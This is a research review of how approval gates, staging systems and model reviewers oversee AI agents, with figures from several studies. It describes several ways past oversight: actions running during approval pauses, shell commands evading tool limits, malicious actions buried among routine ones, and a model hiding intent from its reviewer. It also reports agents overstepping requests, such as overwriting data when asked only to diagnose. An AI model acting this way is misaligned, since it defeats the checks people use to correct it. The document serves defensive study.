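Frameworks often run several actions in parallel within one step. The main failure, shown in the first column of results, is that when one action reaches an approval gate, the framework suspends only that branch and lets the others finish. Suppose the import agent issues two calls at once, one to overwrite the data file and one to e-mail the sales team that the customer list has been cleaned. The e-mail goes out while the overwrite waits for approval. When the developer then rejects the overwrite, the sales team has already read that the list was cleaned.

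Even a fast response can't stop the parallel action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could respond. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate executed during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 after the gate on its own branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore keep risky actions from running during the pause by placing them all after the gate.

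Whether the leak is a fault depends partly on what the developer intended. If the developer did not require separate approval for the e-mail, the framework sent it as instructed. Khan calls the behaviour a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what the frameworks do, and leaves the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

The other failures are more clearly faults. LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, so a payment made early in that step goes out twice. Three frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of finished work. In several of the Python frameworks, cancellation stopped a tool running in the program's main loop but not one running in a separate thread, a difference that an operator pressing "cancel" can't see. OpenAI's framework rejects a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least makes the limitation obvious.

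Some developers would use Temporal, an engine built to resume long workflows after crashes. In Khan's tests, it did not repeat finished work, but it let a parallel action run while an approval was pending.

### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can happen only when a model issues several calls at once. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two lookup tools, and recorded how often models called the consequential tool and a lookup tool together. Khan then took three tasks that tended to produce this pattern and ran them through LangGraph with live models.

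| Model | Runs in which the consequential action executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

Whenever a model issued the calls together, the action executed during the pause. GPT-4o had similar rates on LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

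These rates depend heavily on how Khan connected the models to the framework. The models issued one consequential call alongside harmless lookups. The test program then put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, as a developer might when building approval as a separate step. If the program had attached the approval to the action itself, only the lookups would have gone ahead. The 215 cases therefore show how often models issued parallel calls on tasks chosen to elicit them, and are a poor estimate of how often a gate fails in use.

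The danger is greater when a model issues two consequential actions together and only one of them needs approval. This was uncommon in ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 tool-using turns by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. About one turn in seven contained parallel calls, and these were nearly always lookups. Seventy-one turns contained a change that would need approval, and none of these turns also contained a lookup. Claude always made its changes one at a time, while GPT-4o issued two or more together in 9 of its 52 turns with a change.

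So the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But the frameworks don't enforce this, and the pattern can fail on other tasks. On five tasks that each required two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes, so such tasks are common enough to matter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

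Khan also found 13 public bug reports in which users had run into these kinds of failures, including repeated actions and cancelled runs that kept going. None described an action executing while the user was deciding, but a user could easily miss that.

### One gate outside the framework

Khan shows that a framework of this kind has only three options when a gate suspends its own branch. It can make the other actions in the step wait, which loses the benefit of running them in parallel. It can let some of them take effect during the pause. Or it can require every action to get clearance from a component outside the step's schedule.

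SoundGate, Khan's repair, is such a component. It runs as a separate program, and each tool must ask it for permission before acting. A request names the run and a key that stays the same if the agent retries the action, such as "refund for order 1234". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this action has already been released, refuse it as a duplicate.
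3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework's branches still run ahead of one another, but a branch that gets ahead can now only submit a request. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none executed during the pause. In twenty τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. Saving every decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase it, raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

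The main requirement is that every route to an outside effect passes through the gate. Connecting a tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but someone must find every tool that needs them, and a forgotten tool acts without permission. Khan therefore also tested operating-system settings that stop a tool's process from reaching any network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that the developer will notice. Similar settings can restrict writing to files.

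SoundGate has other drawbacks. If it stops working, all the agent's outside actions stop too. The developer must choose the keys carefully, because an action that gets a new key on each retry can execute twice. Although the program is small, it was hard to get right, and randomised tests found a sequence of requests that made an early version release the same action twice. Some actions also have more than one effect point. For example, a card payment may consist of an authorisation and a later capture, and rejecting the capture leaves the authorisation in place.

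A rejection applies to only one key. If the developer rejects the import agent's overwrite and the agent tries again with a different command, SoundGate may treat the new command as a new action and hold it only if the tool it uses also needs approval. Cancelling the run is safer because SoundGate then refuses everything from that run.

### Staging changes and delaying messages

A developer can often avoid interrupting the agent by delaying the effects of its actions until the end of the task. The agent edits a copy or leaves its messages in an outbox, and nothing outside changes until someone commits the result.

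*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that said whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss. The paper presents YoloFS, a filesystem that holds every change a coding agent makes in a staging area until the user commits it. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been applied, while the originals stay the same. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changed files, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.

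The team tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it took the damage for a normal part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original. The changes were still in the staging area, so the user could reject them.

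The import agent's mistake resembles those three cases because the agent removed the rows on purpose. It would probably look at the list of changes, find what it expected and carry on. The developer would then have to notice that 212 records were missing from a staged file. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made damage easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

Staging also reduces approval requests, since the agent can change project files freely. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code asked the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often (99 and 98 percent).

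Messages and bookings involve other people's systems, so a local copy isn't enough. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation e-mail. Atomix makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds the e-mail until the whole booking is complete, and meanwhile reports it to the agent as queued. In a test, Atomix stopped all 500 e-mails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have. The method suits a confirmation, but it doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to its e-mail before it can continue.

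This grouping of actions is called a transaction, a term from databases, where either every change in a set takes effect or none does. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's entire task. If the task fails, the system rolls back its intermediate effects or compensates for them with further actions.

Compensating for an action, such as by cancelling a hotel booking, is weaker than undoing it. The cancellation may cost a fee, and another guest may have gone elsewhere because the room looked taken. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an agent often can't literally undo its outside effects because it doesn't own the systems it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

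Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random during τ-bench's shop tasks. When each call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, agents using Atomix completed 57 percent of tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects, compared with 0 to 7 percent for most alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying did about as well, at 53 percent. This simpler method may be enough for recovering from ordinary failures, but Atomix has a clearer advantage with e-mails and other actions that restoring a checkpoint can't undo.

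### Deciding which actions to hold

An agent that had to ask before every file search would be of little use, so developers sort actions by how easily someone could reverse them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers, while Mohammadi and colleagues sort by how the software should handle an action:

| Treatment | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Mohammadi and colleagues |
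|---|---|---|
| Execute without asking | Reading, searching, calculating | |
| Execute now, reverse later if necessary | Sending an e-mail, creating a draft, modifying a file (the user is notified) | Editing a file, writing to a database, making a refundable purchase |
| Prepare now, apply at the end | | Writing to local files or memory |
| Hold | Deleting data, sending money, publishing, executing code with side effects | Sending an e-mail, transferring money, physical actions |

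The two schemes disagree about e-mail, which the *Guide* treats as recoverable. That may be reasonable for a note to a colleague, who can read a correction soon after, but not for a message that contains a customer's bank details. The import agent's command is just as hard to classify. It modifies a file, so under the *Guide* the agent could run it at once and notify the developer. But it also executes code with side effects, so it should wait for approval. The command can be reversed only if the file has another copy, which can't be determined from the tool's name or the command itself.

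*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a second scale, how much damage a wrong action would do. In its scheme, the harness first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest, including actions nobody anticipated, to a person for approval. Categories that are too coarse make the harness stop many safe actions, while ones that are too fine are a burden to keep up to date.

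Someone has to supply the labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, defines the labels `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, which a harness can use to assign gates automatically. In Atomix, the label comes from the adapter that connects a tool to the system. *POLAR* (2026) blocks any call if its catalogue of tools and actions lists no acceptable way to reverse it. This raised the average score of four of the six agents tested on airline tasks, but people have to extend the catalogue by hand for each new set of tools.

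All these labels are set before the run begins, and a wrong one can disable the gate. Mohammadi and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels are correct, so their perfect result holds for e-mails that someone has marked as irreversible. If an adapter marked its e-mail tool as reversible, the messages would go out immediately.

The *Guide* also suggests that developers consider dropping the gate for a type of action that users always approve. This is risky when harm is rare, because users would see a long run of harmless actions even if that type of action were occasionally harmful.

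### What a gate on effects can miss

Disclosure can't be reversed, and restoring a file doesn't make a leaked password secret again. Leaked secrets made up 17 percent of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Holding outgoing messages helps only if the gate can identify what they contain. Once an agent has read a secret, it is part of the agent's prefix and may appear later in a summary or an error report. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, even though reading changes nothing on the disk.

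Harm can also build up over steps that each look acceptable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service outage. The agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message to the team. Reading the logs is necessary and notifying the team is expected, but together these steps could send the key to everyone in the channel. Cordon keeps file changes in a copy and messages in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which. At the end of the task, it checks the whole chain before anything takes effect.

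In 45 test workflows, stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 harmful effects in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the stand-ins themselves and designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is little evidence of how Cordon would handle risks they didn't think of. Cordon also checks each task separately, at its end. It can block a command that deletes too many files at once, but an agent that deleted a few files in each of fifty tasks might never reach the limit.

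A gate can also miss a change that the agent makes indirectly. In 77 of the 290 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, shell commands got around limits on the agent's built-in tools, for example by printing a file that the file reader was blocked from opening. Another 52 reports involved filters that checked the text of a command instead of its effect. A filter that blocks the usual delete command won't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. A developer can learn almost nothing from an approval request for `python3 setup.py`, because everything the command will do is inside the script. The overwrite probe also missed most indirect edits. YoloFS avoids this problem for files by applying its rules to the file itself, whichever command touches it. It would not detect a command that deletes rows from a database on another computer.

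Finally, a gate at the effect point shows the action without the reasons behind it. The import agent's command specifies the file and the rows to drop, but doesn't show that the developer asked only for a diagnosis or that the file has no backup. Some systems attach an explanation. For example, *SemaClaw* (2026) sends the user a rationale along with the tool's name and arguments. But if the model writes that rationale, it may invent the reasons, as happened in the steering experiments on tool calls.

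Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, add that agents usually leave no record when they fill a gap with an assumption. They propose checking each call against the requirements of the operation and pausing any call that lacks a necessary detail, depends on something the agent hasn't verified, or makes a major change the user hasn't authorised. Under their proposal, the pause must name what is missing. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, the check blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions, while 75 to 92 percent of authorised scenarios remained usable. For the import agent, the missing items could be confirmation that the data file had been backed up and the developer's authorisation for any edits.

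## How well reviewers do at a checkpoint

A gate can hold the import agent's overwrite until the developer has seen the command, but the 212 records survive only if the developer notices the problem and refuses. The reviewer can also be another model. What either reviewer catches depends partly on what the harness shows.

### What a reviewer can look at

| What the developer reviews | What it shows | What it hides |
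|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | The goal and the intended approach | Details the agent has left open, and any later departure from the plan |
| One action, before it runs | The exact command | The reasons for it, and its effect in combination with later actions |
| The stream of actions, as they run | How each action follows from the last | Little, but an action may take effect before anyone reacts |
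| The finished result | What the agent produced and whether it works | Damage elsewhere, and choices the agent didn't report |

A plan can leave open how the agent will carry it out, as with belief-desire-intention agents, so a developer might approve "find the cause and confirm it" without expecting the agent to overwrite anything. An approved plan is also no more binding on a language model than a to-do list. A harness can make the approval binding by turning the plan into permissions, for example by giving the agent read-only access until the developer approves a plan that includes edits.

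People seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Many users who rejected a plan may have just preferred another approach, so the 39 percent figure is better evidence that users pay attention to plans than that they catch dangerous ones.

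Finished results can be misleading. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong without visibly failing. Participants often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others misread evidence of it. The import agent's result is misleading in the same way, because the import runs and the diagnosis is right.

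Reviewing an agent's work from a summary is harder still. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a short report on a long run can hide the step that mattered, and that the same system often acts, explains the action and vouches for it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices the agent didn't report to the user, such as an assumption it made when the instructions were incomplete.

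### Five models supervising live runs

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides the most direct test of reviewers at a checkpoint. It simulated the back office of an online shop, where small language models worked as agents on tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries or handling a product recall. The five kinds of irreversible action were issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an e-mail, adjusting the stock and declaring the task finished.

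Before each of these actions, a second model, the supervisor, received the run so far and the agent's next action. It could let the agent proceed or, at most once per run, replace the action with one of its own. It could not send the agent an explanation and was not told whether the run would succeed. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

To score an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step. They executed the supervisor's action, a′, and let the agent continue five times. They also did this with the agent's original action, a_t, because an agent may recover without help when it gets a second try. With Y equal to 1 for a continuation that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the effect is

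(1/5) Σ_j Y_j(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ_j Y_j(t, a_t)

The net score averages this over all 87 runs, in percentage points, and deducts 5 points for every intervention.

| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failing runs | Failing runs with an intervention, of 62 | False alarms in 25 good runs | Tokens written per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 | 3 | 8,660 |
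| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 | 3 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and in few good ones, so they could mostly tell when something was wrong. They differed more in how well they used their one intervention. The two that wrote the most at each check did best. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is a small open-weight model that would be practical to run before every irreversible action. The data are not enough to tell which of those two is better, and only three of the ten pairwise differences between supervisors remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

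All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while most of the successful ones came from a stronger agent. A supervisor could therefore have scored well by recognising an agent's style. To test for this, Canale and Soulis gave four of the supervisors six more successful runs by the weaker agents. False alarms were rarer on the weaker agents' successes (8 percent) than on the stronger agent's (18 percent), which suggests that the supervisors were judging the work.

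The test is also easier than real oversight in some ways. It included only failures the agent would nearly always repeat, and the agents made honest mistakes without trying to hide anything. The harness marked every irreversible action correctly.

### Why a good diagnoser was the weakest supervisor

In the other half of the benchmark, models diagnosed the same 62 failed runs after they ended. They saw each whole run, knew it had failed, and could replace the action at any step. The scoring accepts any step where changing one action rescues the run, so models didn't have to name the decisive step, which judges elsewhere had rarely done. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, close to the best result among 13 models. When it supervised the same runs live, the gain was 30.6 points.

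The narrower choice of steps doesn't explain the gap. In 90 percent of its later diagnoses, Sol chose a step where the live supervisor could also have acted, and those corrections gained 48.2 points. What differed was how Sol intervened live:

- It made the agent read a document or an order in 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors.
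- It acted earliest, on average about 31 percent of the way through the run.
- In 40 percent of the runs, it acted at an earlier step than the one it later named as the place to correct.

After an early instruction to read something, the agent still makes all the later choices and can make the same mistake. By then, Sol had used its only intervention. With hindsight, Sol could place the correction exactly where the mistake was. Sol also wrote the least at each check, which may have contributed.

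This explanation is plausible, but Canale and Soulis did not test it by, for example, forcing Sol to wait. Acting early isn't always a handicap. In the later diagnoses, corrections in the first quarter of a run gained 47 points, more than those in the middle. A supervisor that could intervene several times might also lose much less by starting with a request to read. The three other models that played both roles showed no clear gap, so the result is a reason not to choose a supervisor by its diagnoses, but only weak evidence that skill at diagnosis and skill at supervision are generally separate.

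In one of the diagnosed runs, success depended heavily on the exact correction. An agent had to compensate a customer and sent an incomplete e-mail. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, after which at least four of five continuations succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best live supervisor, instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent's own refund was left unchanged.

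### How false alarms add up

A supervisor that checks a run many times has many chances to stop a sound one. If each check raises a false alarm with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Runs in ReplayRCA had 17 checkpoints on average. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per check, the supervisor would stop about 58 percent of sound runs of that length at least once (1 − 0.95^17). With 38 checkpoints, the most in any run, the figure is 86 percent. To stop only 5 percent of sound runs with 17 checkpoints, the supervisor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent per check.

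Real errors tend to cluster. A supervisor that misreads the refund policy may object to every refund in one run and to nothing in the next. It would then stop fewer sound runs than the formula predicts, but stop some of them repeatedly. The supervisors in the benchmark also had false-alarm rates well below 5 percent per check. Three false alarms in 25 runs correspond to about 0.75 percent per check, and GPT-6 Luna's eight correspond to just over 2 percent.

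The same calculation applies to the activation probe for file overwrites. It flagged 1.7 percent of calls when the agent only had to diagnose a bug. At that rate, it would interrupt about half of all 40-call runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews tool calls in place of the user and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real calls. When a call is blocked, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so after a false alarm it usually needs only one retry. The system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms were nearly harmless in ReplayRCA too, because the agent could still finish the task after an unnecessary replacement.

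A person who reviewed every alarm would see mostly false ones. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 83 percent of dangerous calls and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the rest. In 1,000 calls, it would raise about four false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so a reviewer who approved every flagged call would be right about five times out of six.

### How often people approve and interrupt

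Users of coding agents approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of them, and in August 2026 it reported 97 percent. A careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97 percent were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

More worryingly, in June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, and a Python script can overwrite almost any file. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

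Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

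That may be right, but an interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in before any harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Interrupting is also the only way to object for someone who has turned off approval prompts.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions help when the model is uncertain, but the import agent treated removing the rows as an ordinary way to confirm its diagnosis, so it had no reason to ask.

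### What happens when the prompt is dangerous

To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

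Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer with customer records at risk. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 percent is so low that developers could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

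People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who approved or rejected each action individually let through 96 of 238 overreaching ones, or 40 percent. Seven of the 18 actions were overreaching, so participants had reason to keep reading the requests. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to real use.

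In the same experiment, other participants wrote four permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain (95 percent interval: 10 to 40 points). Like a robot's safety filter, a rule covers only the harms its author thought of.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue would do to a guard that decides which actions to send to a person. This is a simulation and no people took part. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent:

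r(ℓ) = max( 0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C) )

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions with risk scores from a language model. If the guard sends very few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones run unchecked. If it sends too many, the tired reviewer approves them. With C at 25, the best guard sent 64 percent of actions for review and 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent everything, 57 percent did.

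An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the simulated guard sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When the guard sent 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The simulation finds that reviewing only some actions works better than reviewing all of them, but this follows from the fatigue curve it assumes, so it can't confirm that the same is true of real reviewers. The accuracy it assumes for fresh reviewers also looks far too high compared with Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands while fresh. Most of the testers' failures came before any long series of prompts, so fewer prompts alone might not have helped them much.

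### Models in place of the approval prompt

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a model that reviews an agent's actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the reviewer scored worse in tests when they were included. It also treats anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. The import agent's reviewer would therefore receive a request for a diagnosis followed by a command that overwrites the data, and would have a fair chance of detecting the mismatch.

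An earlier version of this classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

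besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate stress test that focused on vague requests of this kind. The system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 percent). The 128 scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage an action could do. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Labels for vague requests are debatable, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Even so, the reported miss rates range from 17 to 81 percent, so a single rate means little without knowing which cases were tested.

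Some of those misses never reached the classifier. It reviews shell commands, but Claude Code can edit files inside the project folder without review, on the assumption that version control can restore them. If the import agent used the editing tool on a data file that nobody had saved to version control, no reviewer would see the edit.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can edit files and run commands freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected 7. After the rejections, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer rejected 90.3 percent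 of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

This reviewer would also miss the overwrite if the customer records were in the agent's own workspace, because the command would never leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or act where the reviewer doesn't look.

### What the rules ask for

An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report, which is non-binding guidance, acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long run. It recommends structured human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Oversight can combine approvals, monitoring, later review in batches and help from other AI systems. People must also be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse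 the agent using controls it can't tamper with.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent repairing an import script would not normally be one. The article requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

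Neither text requires an overseer to find the moment when the agent decided. The Singapore consensus ties its intervention points to actions, and Article 14 deals with a system's operation and output, so both can apply to a learned policy that has no decision point. Article 14 does mention a decision in its stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The organisation using the system makes that decision, which is easy to locate.

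Both texts still depend on someone knowing which actions are risky or what a system's output means. They also do more to ensure that people can intervene than that they intervene successfully. Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command, but 86 percent of them approved it.

### Approving each action or watching and interrupting

When an action needs approval, it doesn't run until someone agrees. Without that requirement, someone watching has to notice the command and react before it takes effect. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the overwrite would take a fraction of a second. Tests of agent frameworks also showed that a cancelled action can still go through.

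Frequent approval requests use up reviewers' attention on harmless actions and encourage people to switch the checks off. Someone who approves actions one at a time can also miss that an agent has moved from diagnosing a problem to repairing it, which a person following the whole run can see. Anthropic argues on these grounds that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether they can monitor and intervene effectively. The company benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. Its evidence shows that experienced users change how they supervise, but doesn't measure whether they prevent more harm.

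Developers can choose an option between the two and require approval only for tool calls that look irreversible. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8 percent of nearly a million calls by its customers' agents. At that rate, a reviewer would see about one prompt in every 125 calls and would have time to read it. But the estimate relied on a Claude model judging each call from its context, and such a judge might not know that the import agent's data file had no backup.

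Shi and DiFranzo likewise favour checks before an agent acts when the change is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when other people are affected. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents about agents to see which controls a reader could identify. Forty made clear how agents reach their tools, but only 6 made clear where the checkpoints are. Developers may have controls that they don't publish, but a customer choosing an agent usually can't tell from the documentation which of its actions will wait for approval.
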